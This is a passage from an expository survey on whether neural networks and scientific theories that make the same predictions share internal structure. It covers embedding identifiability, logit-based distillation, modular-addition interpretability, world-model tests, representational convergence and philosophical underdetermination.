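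Trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how far the result holds in practice. They measured the similarity of two networks' representations by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set of vectors is an invertible linear map of the other and 0 if the two sets have no linear relation. In a simulated task with 18 categories and two-dimensional embeddings, the correlation between two networks with different random starting weights approached 1 after about 4,000 training steps. On small photographs, similarity rose with more training, more data and wider networks.

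They also compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The embeddings in the last layer correlated much more strongly between versions than the representations in three earlier layers did. That fits the theorem, although it does not strictly apply because the versions differ in size and make different forecasts.

### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Researchers often find that simple geometry inside language models reflects meaning. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask whether a property like this, if found in one model, must appear in every model that makes the same forecasts.

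Marconato and colleagues first drop the diversity condition and let the models have embeddings of different sizes. Suppose a network has two-dimensional embeddings and only two outputs, "yes" and "no", whose vectors differ by (1, 0). Only the first component of each embedding then affects the forecast, and the second could be anything, including a complicated nonlinear function of the first. In general, only some dimensions of the embeddings and output vectors contribute to the log odds. They prove that two models make the same forecasts exactly when these contributing parts match under suitable invertible linear maps. Both models must therefore have the same number of contributing dimensions, even if one has far longer vectors.

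Within those dimensions, the two differences above are parallel if and only if the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. If the multiple is 1, "easiest" is ten times as likely as "easy" in exactly the contexts where "luckiest" is ten times as likely as "lucky". Since the forecasts determine whether this relationship holds, it holds for either all equivalent models or none.

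The same goes for a property that Marconato and colleagues call relational linearity. Take a text $s$ and append a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if some matrix $B$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$f(s\,q) = B f(s) + b$$

for every text $s$. One can then calculate the odds that the model would give to "yes" and "no" from the embedding of the text alone, without asking the question. If Ben's model has the same forecasts and both models meet the diversity condition, we can substitute $f = A f'$ and get $f'(s\,q) = A^{-1} B A f'(s) + A^{-1} b$. So Ben's model has the property too, with a different matrix and vector. Without the diversity condition, the result holds if the property involves only the contributing dimensions.

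Equal forecasts don't fully explain why researchers see so much linear structure. Researchers often find it by plotting the directions in which the vectors vary most. An equivalent model could have huge distortions in dimensions that don't affect its forecasts, and these would dominate the plot and hide the parallel lines. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training method or architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others.

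### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated embeddings

All of these results assume exactly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' outputs, averaged over the inputs, does not guarantee similar internal representations.

A simple version of their construction has four outputs and two-dimensional vectors. In Ada's network, the output vectors for A, B, C and D point north, east, south and west, and all have length $\rho$. Each input has one obvious answer, and its embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as that answer's output vector. Ben's network is the same except that B points south and C points east, and the embeddings of inputs whose answers are B or C have moved with them.

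No linear map turns Ada's embeddings into Ben's. In her network A and C point in opposite directions, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in his network they are at right angles. Making the output vectors longer leaves the embeddings unchanged, but both networks become more certain of the same answers. When $\rho$ is 3, each gives the obvious answer a probability of 91 per cent, and the divergence between them is about 0.13. (The divergences in this section use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.) When $\rho$ is 9, the probability is 99.98 per cent and the divergence is about 0.001.

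The networks still disagree about the unlikely answers. When $\rho$ is 9 and the obvious answer is A, Ada's network makes B about 8,000 times as likely as C, and Ben's reverses that ratio. This barely affects the divergence because it weights each disagreement by the probability of the output, and B and C together have a probability of about 0.01 per cent.

In this small example, one direction in Ada's embeddings still matches one in Ben's, so the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. With more outputs, some permutations destroy almost all of the linear relation. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

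Training two networks to fit the data better doesn't guarantee that they will have similar embeddings. If every input in a dataset has only one label, both networks can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score on the data even though no linear map relates their embeddings.

### A distance that controls the embeddings

The embeddings are log odds in other coordinates, so a distance that compares log probabilities directly should control them better. Nielsen and colleagues define one by dividing each output's log probability by the standard deviation, across inputs, of that output's log odds against a reference output. For each output, they subtract one network's scaled log probabilities from the other's and measure how much the difference varies between inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged, and their distance is the largest variation found either way. Two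 further terms, with very small weights, compare the two networks' standard deviations.

Lengthening all the output vectors increases both the log odds and the scales, so it can't hide a disagreement about unlikely outputs. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32.

If the distance between two networks is at most $\varepsilon$, and some conditions slightly stronger than diversity hold, then

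$$\text{dissimilarity of the embeddings} \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is again the number of components. The dissimilarity is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the networks are linearly equivalent in the sense of the earlier theorem. The same bound applies to the output vectors. The limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and about 0.0007 for embeddings with 768 components. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since the dissimilarity they measured grew more slowly than the bound.

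They looked for the effect of permuted outputs in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The embeddings had two dimensions, so they could be plotted directly. Each category formed a cluster, and the truck and car clusters were always neighbours. But in one network the truck cluster was between the car and ship clusters, and in another, trained in the same way, it was between the car and horse clusters. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

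This experiment shows that networks can perform equally well with dissimilar embeddings, but it isn't an example of the theorem. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, roughly the divergence between a forecast of 100 per cent and one of 32 per cent. Their distance on the new measure was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative.

The other experiment used points in a plane, labelled by their direction from the centre. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those that were more than 90 per cent accurate. Wider networks were closer to each other on the new distance, varied less from one training run to the next, and had more similar embeddings. So wider networks may be more likely to reach the same solution, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

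### Matching logits

The distance in the 2025 paper is complicated, and a later paper replaces it with a simpler one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the networks' *logits*, which are the inner products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the network converts them to probabilities. After shifting each network's logits so that they add up to zero for every input, they take the squared differences between the networks, add them up over the outputs, and average over the inputs. If $d^2$ is the result, the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

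$$1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first network's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the $M$ directions in which they can vary. For the four-output example, $d^2$ is $2\rho^2$, or 162 when $\rho$ is 9, although the divergence is only 0.001.

The paper also shows how far one can get with the ordinary divergence. If both networks give every output a probability of at least $\tau$ for every input, and $\tau$ is less than 1/3, then

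$$d^2 \le \frac{4 (\ln \tau)^2}{\tau} \times \text{divergence}.$$

This excludes the construction with ever longer output vectors, because its smallest probabilities tend to zero. But in a model with 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't be more than 1/50,000, and the factor in front of the divergence is then about 23 million. Real language models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. Apart from the logarithms, no bound of this kind can have a better dependence on $\tau$.

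The difference matters for *distillation*, in which one trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The usual method minimises the divergence between them. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two methods that minimise differences between logits, one using absolute differences and the other squared differences. In one test the teacher had learned to recognise 33 bird species and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest, and a linear classifier could read both from its ten-dimensional embeddings. These are the averages over five teachers with five students each:

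| Network | Accuracy on species | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on divergence identified species slightly more accurately than its teacher, but a linear classifier predicted the attributes from the student's embeddings barely better than chance (0.03). Under the diversity condition, any information that is linearly readable from the teacher's embeddings must also be present in its log odds, including those of species to which it assigns very low probability. The student could identify the species without closely matching the log odds of these unlikely species.

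However, these results don't cleanly separate the effect of the distance from the effect of training. On the bird images and an artificial dataset, the students trained on logits also had a smaller divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The divergence-trained students therefore weren't especially close to their teachers on either measure, and part of the gap may come from how well each method trains. The logit-trained students' advantage was smaller on a third dataset of photographs in 100 categories, with correlations of about 0.77 against 0.52. None of the tests used a language model.

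The logits of unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, and a student that matches them will learn the noise too. Some researchers find that networks trained in the ordinary way have linearly similar embeddings, which the weak guarantee for divergence can't explain. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as what happens early in training, may be responsible.

### Which kind of closeness learning delivers

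The merging theorems guarantee the weaker kind of closeness. Total variation distance, like the divergence, gives little weight to improbable events, so Ada and Ben's forecasts could merge while the two of them still disagreed about what would follow a zero. Similarly, two networks can be close in both measures and still rank unlikely tokens in opposite orders.

Merging, however, concerns learners who keep updating on a single growing sequence, while Nielsen and colleagues compare two finished networks over a fixed distribution of inputs. A Solomonoff predictor has no embeddings to compare. In the permutation argument, both networks change as the divergence shrinks, whereas a learner usually approaches one fixed process.

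Suppose a fixed network of this form generates the data, there are finitely many inputs and outputs, and the network satisfies the diversity condition. Every output then has positive probability. If a learner with the same kind of network and the same number of dimensions makes forecasts that converge to the true probabilities for every input, its log odds converge to the true log odds. Its embeddings therefore approach an invertible linear map of the true ones, so two such learners come to agree up to a linear map.

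But this can take a very long time. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the bound above guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 0.00000004. A learner whose total expected divergence from the truth is at most 10 bits, like Ada in the earlier example, could exceed that level on about 160 million steps, and this number grows as the least likely tokens become rarer.

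## What has been found inside networks that predict alike

The theorems about embeddings cover a network's last layer but not how the network computes it. Researchers have studied this by training networks until they perform equally well and then examining their internal computations. The best-studied task is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12.

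### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping back to 0 at 59. Each network learned a vector for every number, and in many networks these vectors lay on circles, like the numbers on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that a network of this kind adds the angles of the two numbers, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply the coordinates of one vector by those of the other, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that lets one position in the input draw on the others.

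With attention held constant, so that it could no longer multiply, the networks learned a different method, called the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two vectors to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both come to 1. The midpoints of these and all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, so the network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

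This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c the logits

$$\cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\cos\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big).$$

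Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for every pair of inputs. With θ at 30 degrees, Pizza gives the right answer a logit of 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues tested a Pizza network and a Clock network that were both right every time when intact. When they kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, with the errors at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network was 91 per cent accurate and the Clock network was still always right.

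One can distinguish Pizza from Clock without removing anything. Pizza uses only the average of the two numbers' vectors, so changing either vector has the same effect on the output. A measure of this symmetry, which is 100 per cent when the effects are identical, was 99 per cent for the Pizza network and 33 per cent for the Clock network. The Pizza network's logits also depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts.

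Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention between these extremes. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may have used both. But in most, the vectors didn't form clean circles. About a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. How the others do the task is mostly unknown.

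These networks give the same answer to every sum, but not exactly the same probabilities, because a Pizza network's confidence varies from sum to sum. Their forecasts are therefore only nearly equal, and for such networks theory guarantees little about internal structure.

### One algorithm or several?

Addition on a clock is a *group*, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The ways of reordering a list form another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount a dispute about whether networks learn all groups in the same way. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that they do, by representing each operation as a matrix (a rotation, in the case of a clock) and multiplying the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical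 conditions and concluded that they use *cosets* instead.

A coset is a class of operations that are alike in some respect. For example, the reorderings of a pack of cards that put the ace of spades on top form a coset. In addition with the numbers from 0 to 5, numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 form a coset, which gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A network can find an answer by identifying the cosets that contain it. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

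McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of the method for 59, a prime with no smaller divisors for the exact version to use. The activity of most neurons in their networks rises and falls in a wave as the input number increases. A wave that repeats three times between 0 and 58 might peak at 0, be almost as high at 20 and 39, and be a little lower at 19 and 40. A neuron that follows this wave is active only on numbers that roughly share a remainder, a set the paper calls an approximate coset. Each wave makes some answers less likely, and several waves together leave one answer clearly the most likely.

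The number of waves needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for a clock of 59 numbers, five waves with randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer's logit will beat every other by more than a tenth of its own value. For 5,900 numbers, nine waves are enough for the same guarantee. Networks of the kind Zhong and colleagues trained had between three and seven waves, and the number grew logarithmically when McCracken and colleagues enlarged the clock.

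McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with a sum of simple waves and lose no accuracy. In transformers this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. For a clock with 66 numbers, which has smaller divisors, the networks tended to use the frequencies that give exact cosets. The researchers conclude that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They suggest that the same holds for all groups, but they tested only clocks. For reorderings they rely on Stander's results, and the many other groups remain to be studied.

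This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues measured. The two networks do the same thing if we describe them as choosing waves that pick out approximate cosets, but they differ in how they combine two vectors. Which description to use depends on what we want to predict. The first, coarser description predicts how many frequencies a network will learn for a clock of a given size. It can't predict which sums a network will get wrong if someone removes a circle, because that depends on whether the network averages or multiplies. As with the programs for the squares, we can't say whether these networks use the same algorithm until we specify which changes to the network the answer should cover.

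### Several explanations of one network

We may find more than one algorithm in a single network, even at a fixed level of description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to try every possible explanation of a given type, which nobody can do for a large network.

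There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and to answer yes if only the first holds. Another is to check whether only the left input is true and whether only the right one is, and to answer yes if either holds. To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers look for neurons that hold the intermediate results and change their values. If we think certain neurons record whether both inputs are true, we can run the network on two true inputs, copy the values of those neurons, and paste them into a run where only one input is true. The answer should change from yes to no. If every such swap has the effect the algorithm predicts, the algorithm gets a perfect score.

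Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network, and each got perfect scores in several different places. They then took the opposite approach, looking first for a small part of the network that does the whole job alone and then asking what its neurons compute. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and a single part could be consistently interpreted as several different series of logical steps.

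This is more worrying than the case of the lamps, where switching one by hand would have settled which model was right. Here the tests already include interventions, and they still don't single out one explanation. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so each neuron takes at most four values, and it is easy to match four values to almost any intermediate result. A task with millions of inputs would rule out many more candidate explanations. It would also require a larger network, with more places to find them, so it isn't obvious whether more or fewer would pass the tests.

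Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that such explanations are worthless. One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that it predict the network's behaviour and let us control it, in which case two algorithms that both pass every swap are equally good. If we want the one true account, we need stricter tests, and the paper discusses several.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

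Interfering with a network can also reveal large differences between networks with the same outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, which is an unusually complete test of its behaviour. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so one can view it as a picture too.

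One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to reproduce with small random changes. Over many generations, they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took the same arrangement of neurons, gave it random connection weights, and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. The two pictures look identical.

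The two networks produce matching outputs, but their neurons differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied a single weight in the bred network, the mouth opened or an eye winked. The same kind of change in the trained network distorted the whole picture. The researchers compare the trained network to badly organised software, with the same logic copied into several places and unrelated functions tangled together.

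Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly in other coordinates, as when Ben's variables were rotated versions of Ada's. They looked for better axes and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the difference remained. The choice of comparison is a more serious limitation. People chose the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull partly because their random variants looked interesting, which probably favoured networks that vary in sensible ways. So the experiment shows how different two networks with the same output can be, but gives little evidence of how common either type is. It covers three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues picked the weight changes shown in the paper, though they published the rest.

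It is hard to judge whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests it didn't have one mechanism for adding. But three trials are few, and this flaw is visible in the outputs, without looking inside the model. They argue that newer models may make fewer such mistakes while still having the same disorder underneath, as in the skull example. That is possible, but a lack of mistakes isn't evidence for it.

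### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Differences inside two networks that predict equally well may show when the networks have to learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has found the law behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those shapes by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, and his law applied to other problems too.

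Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

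They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs on each of five samples. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search on a simpler model that received the true masses, velocities and positions produced Newton's formula every time.

Part of this result can be discounted because the orbits don't determine the size of the force. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, and a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so two planets of different mass can follow practically the same path under very different forces. A learner could therefore predict the orbits perfectly with no way to infer the size of the force. The model that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. But this can't explain the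 whole result, because the network also got the direction of the force and the way it changes along a single orbit wrong, and neither depends on knowing the mass.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They trained five types of network to predict the next move, and most of the predicted moves were legal. Then they labelled every position 0 or 1 at random, trained each network further on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relies on positions should give the same label to games that reach the same position, and often different labels to games that don't.

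In four of the five types of network, learning to predict moves made networks treat games in the same position more consistently than ones that started from scratch. But in all five, it also made them more likely to treat different positions alike. Vafa and colleagues found that this happened especially when the positions allowed the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one.

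This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the transformer distinguished between pasts with the same next-symbol forecast, because the two experiments measure different things. A regression can find distinctions that the network doesn't rely on, whereas further training shows which ones it relies on when it has little data. The outcome of further training also depends on the training method, so it describes the network and that method together.

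### Equations that pass the same tests

One can also ask an AI system to write a law down, instead of looking for the law inside a network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, gave nine language models 80 simulated systems to investigate, such as populations that compete for hidden resources. The models chose experiments within a budget and wrote a small program to describe each system. They were scored only on their predictions, including predictions for conditions outside the usual range, interventions and much longer runs. Separately, Ji and colleagues compared each program with the one that had generated the data.

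Of 720 attempts, 230 passed. Only 6 of the 230 programs had the same terms as the true one, apart from the values of the coefficients, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables. The right variables influenced one another in 177 of the programs that passed (77 per cent), compared with 43 per cent of those that failed. So good predictions are evidence of the right structure, but they don't guarantee it. In one ecological system, a model from OpenAI correctly found two hidden resources and passed, but its program differed from the true one in which population used up which resource.

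Many of these differences are probably harmless. A program could pass while being off by up to a tenth of the system's normal variation, and two curves that level off in slightly different ways can easily agree that closely. Some of the programs might fail a stricter test. But the tests already went well beyond passive observation, so these programs agree on more than the forecasts that Ada, Ben and Cleo shared about the lamps.

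### Are networks becoming more alike?

The cases above concern how far networks can differ, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that in practice networks are becoming more similar. As image models and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together. A language model trained on captions and an image model trained on the photographs might both put a beach closer to a harbour than to a kitchen. Huh and colleagues suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

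If they are right, the convergence goes beyond what equal forecasts could explain, since an image model and a language model don't forecast the same things. But the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. A common measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Another measure, called CKA, compares the two networks' tables of how similar every pair of items is. A score of 1 means that the tables match, apart from scale.

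Both measures can miss a real match. Two networks can make identical forecasts and still differ in how similarly they represent two items, as the example of the rescaled embeddings showed.

Other measures can find a match that isn't there. Suppose we give each of 1,000 pictures two sets of ten random numbers. The best linear map from one set to the other will account for only about 1 per cent of the variation. With 1,000 random numbers in each set, the map will fit perfectly because it has enough free parameters to match anything. A measure that allows such maps will tend to make larger networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises it as the possibility that some of the apparent agreement comes from the growing number of chance correlations.

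Shared architecture can also produce similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Trained models had an average CKA score of 0.61, while models with random weights scored 0.86, so training made the models less alike on this measure. The similarity that remained was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and it was greatest for hard problems that the models got wrong. The paper concludes that language models share a representation of their input but not the steps that lead from it to an answer.

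The comparison with random weights shows that a score of 0.61 means little until one knows what the same measure gives for untrained networks. The trained models may still have learned something in common. Untrained networks may look alike because they mostly pass on similarities already present in their input, while trained networks could agree on subtler relations and still get a lower score.

Opinions still differ on how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, but also reports that the measures are inconsistent with one another and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Most of the evidence comes from networks that process fixed images and texts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied the question for models that predict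 the results of actions. Such models would provide a better test, since two models can treat the same scenes as similar but predict different results when someone moves an object.

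## Scientific theories with the same observable consequences

Scientific theories can also agree about everything we observe and disagree about what lies behind it. Some philosophers worry that this is always so, and the usual argument has three steps:

1. Every theory has empirically equivalent rivals, which have the same observable consequences but differ about things we can't observe.
2. Evidence can't favour a theory over a rival of this kind.
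3. So nobody is justified in believing what a theory implies about unobservable things, such as electrons or the curvature of space.

Observable consequences here include the results of every possible experiment. Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's models of the lamps don't have the same observable consequences, because switching a lamp by hand would show which one is right.

People usually trace the argument to Pierre Duhem, W. V. O. Quine and Bas van Fraassen, but none of them made it in exactly this form. Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with many others, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for a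 planet they called Vulcan, but this time the theory was wrong. Duhem also noted that refuting one theory of light doesn't prove its competitor, because light may be something nobody has thought of.

Quine extended the point about failed predictions to all beliefs, including logic and mathematics. Van Fraassen argued in 1980 that science aims only at theories that are true about what we can observe. Many readers think he based this on the existence of rival theories with the same observable consequences. Kyle Stanford, who surveys the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, considers that a misreading.

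### Does every theory have a rival?

André Kukla proposed a way to construct a rival to any theory T that has the same observable consequences. The rival is the claim that T's observable consequences are all true but T itself is false. Stanford objects that this is no different from Descartes's demon, who feeds us false experiences. Such a rival gives us as much reason to doubt tables as electrons, so it raises no special problem for science.

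Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, compares Kukla's rival theories to a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils in place. We need the Earth's ordinary history to work out which fossils there should be, but under this geology that history never happened. The fossils are also no better evidence for 4004 BC than for 8008 BC or last week.

Van Fraassen gives a less artificial example. Newton believed in absolute space, and so believed that the universe as a whole has a definite velocity. Suppose two rocks move in the same direction at 3 and 5 km/s. If we add 100 km/s to the velocity of everything, they move at 103 and 105 km/s, and the gap between them still grows by 2 km every second. The added velocity changes no distance or acceleration, so Newton's laws still hold. Each possible velocity for the universe therefore gives a different theory with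 the same observable consequences. Stanford replies that a defender of Newton's mechanics can leave the velocity out. Someone who believed in the wrong velocity would still be right about almost everything else.

In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that we have no general reason to expect a theory to have rivals with the same observable consequences. Those consequences depend on what we can observe and on the other beliefs we use to derive predictions, and both change. For example, the particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse, but nobody could test this until Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds. Defenders of underdetermination can answer that a theory might always have such a rival, even if the rival changes over time.

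The philosopher John Earman offered a harder case from cosmology. We can receive light from only part of the universe, and general relativity allows universes that differ in overall shape, not just in how we describe them, yet look the same to an observer who lives forever. Norton considers the example contrived, since all observers together could distinguish the universes, though he grants that they could never collect their results in one place. Earman thought a few such cases should make us suspect many more. Most philosophers disagree, because the convincing cases all come from highly mathematical physics.

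Stanford thinks the more serious threat comes from theories that aren't equivalent. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of a theory that fitted their evidence as well as the one they accepted, and that later replaced it. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's. We are probably overlooking such alternatives now. This would also matter to a Bayesian learner, which is guaranteed to converge only if some hypothesis on its list is suitably close to the truth. Solomonoff's predictor includes every computable alternative from the start, which people can't do.

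### Can evidence favour one of two equivalent theories?

The second step assumes that evidence supports a theory only by being one of its consequences, and that it supports all theories with that consequence equally. Laudan and Leplin gave an example that makes this look absurd, the claim that reading scripture causes puberty in boys. The claim implies that boys who read scripture will reach puberty, and they do, but this is no evidence for the claim. Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't imply it. For example, seeing one black crow makes it more likely that the next crow will be black.

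They also argued that evidence can support a theory indirectly, by supporting a more general theory that implies it. Suppose theories A and B make the same predictions, and a general theory G implies A. If G is false, A and B are equally likely. A learner who gives G a probability of 0.5 then gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. If evidence from a different field raises the probability of G to 0.9, the probability of A rises to 0.95 and that of B falls to 0.05. The odds in favour of A increase from 3:1 to 19:1, although neither A nor B has any consequences of its own in that field.

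This is consistent with the result that the odds between hypotheses with identical forecasts never change. The learner thinks evidence for G is more likely if A is true than if B is, so A and B make different forecasts once we include the learner's other beliefs. The odds do stay fixed between whole systems of belief that agree about every observation.

But fixed odds need not be even. Someone who starts out a thousand times more confident in ordinary geology than in the version that begins in 4004 BC will remain so. To conclude that we should believe neither system, we would also have to show that they deserve similar confidence at the start. People appeal to qualities such as simplicity to argue that one theory deserves more confidence than another. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) examines how far such qualities can settle actual cases in science.

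### Are the rivals really different theories?

Norton has a more surprising objection, that giving an example of two theories with the same observable consequences undermines the argument the example is meant to support. Theories usually have too many observable consequences to list, so we can describe them all only by using the theories' unobservable parts. A short proof that two theories have the same consequences must therefore match the unobservable parts of one with those of the other. If some part of one theory has no match, the predictions evidently don't need it, and it may correspond to nothing in the world. So whenever we can prove equivalence in a few pages, we can't rule out that the two are formulations of the same theory.

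His examples include Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an ether, a medium that fills space and has its own state of rest. With suitable adjustments, the theory predicts the same slowed clocks and shortened rods as Einstein's special relativity, but no experiment can reveal what is at rest in the ether. Lorentz continued to believe in the ether, while most physicists concluded that there was no such state of rest to discover.

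Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call this answer the "identical rivals" response. They add that it may never be appropriate, based on an argument adapted from Laudan and Leplin. The reasoning is presumably that two theories can't be the same theory now if new instruments might one day distinguish them.

The lamps are a test of Norton's argument. Even after Ben accepted that X controls Y, he and Ada disagreed about how often Y copies X, and so about what Y would have done on a particular day if X had been off. A few lines of arithmetic show that both models give the same probabilities for the outcomes of every experiment on the lamps, yet they aren't two formulations of one model. Norton could say that facts about what would have happened on a particular day are superfluous, but a court that has to decide whether a treatment killed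 a patient needs such facts. So a claim may be useful even if it adds nothing to our predictions.

### Mechanics and quantum mechanics

Norton's diagnosis works best for the two forms of quantum mechanics that physicists developed in the mid-1920s. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan calculated with matrices, which are tables of numbers, and Erwin Schrödinger calculated with waves. A guitar string's shape at a given moment determines the strengths of its overtones, and those strengths determine its shape. Similarly, a quantum wave corresponds to a list of numbers, and an operation on waves corresponds to a matrix. Norton notes that the translation loses nothing if matrix mechanics is formulated richly enough, and that the original theories and proofs of 1926 were less tidy than in physicists' usual account.

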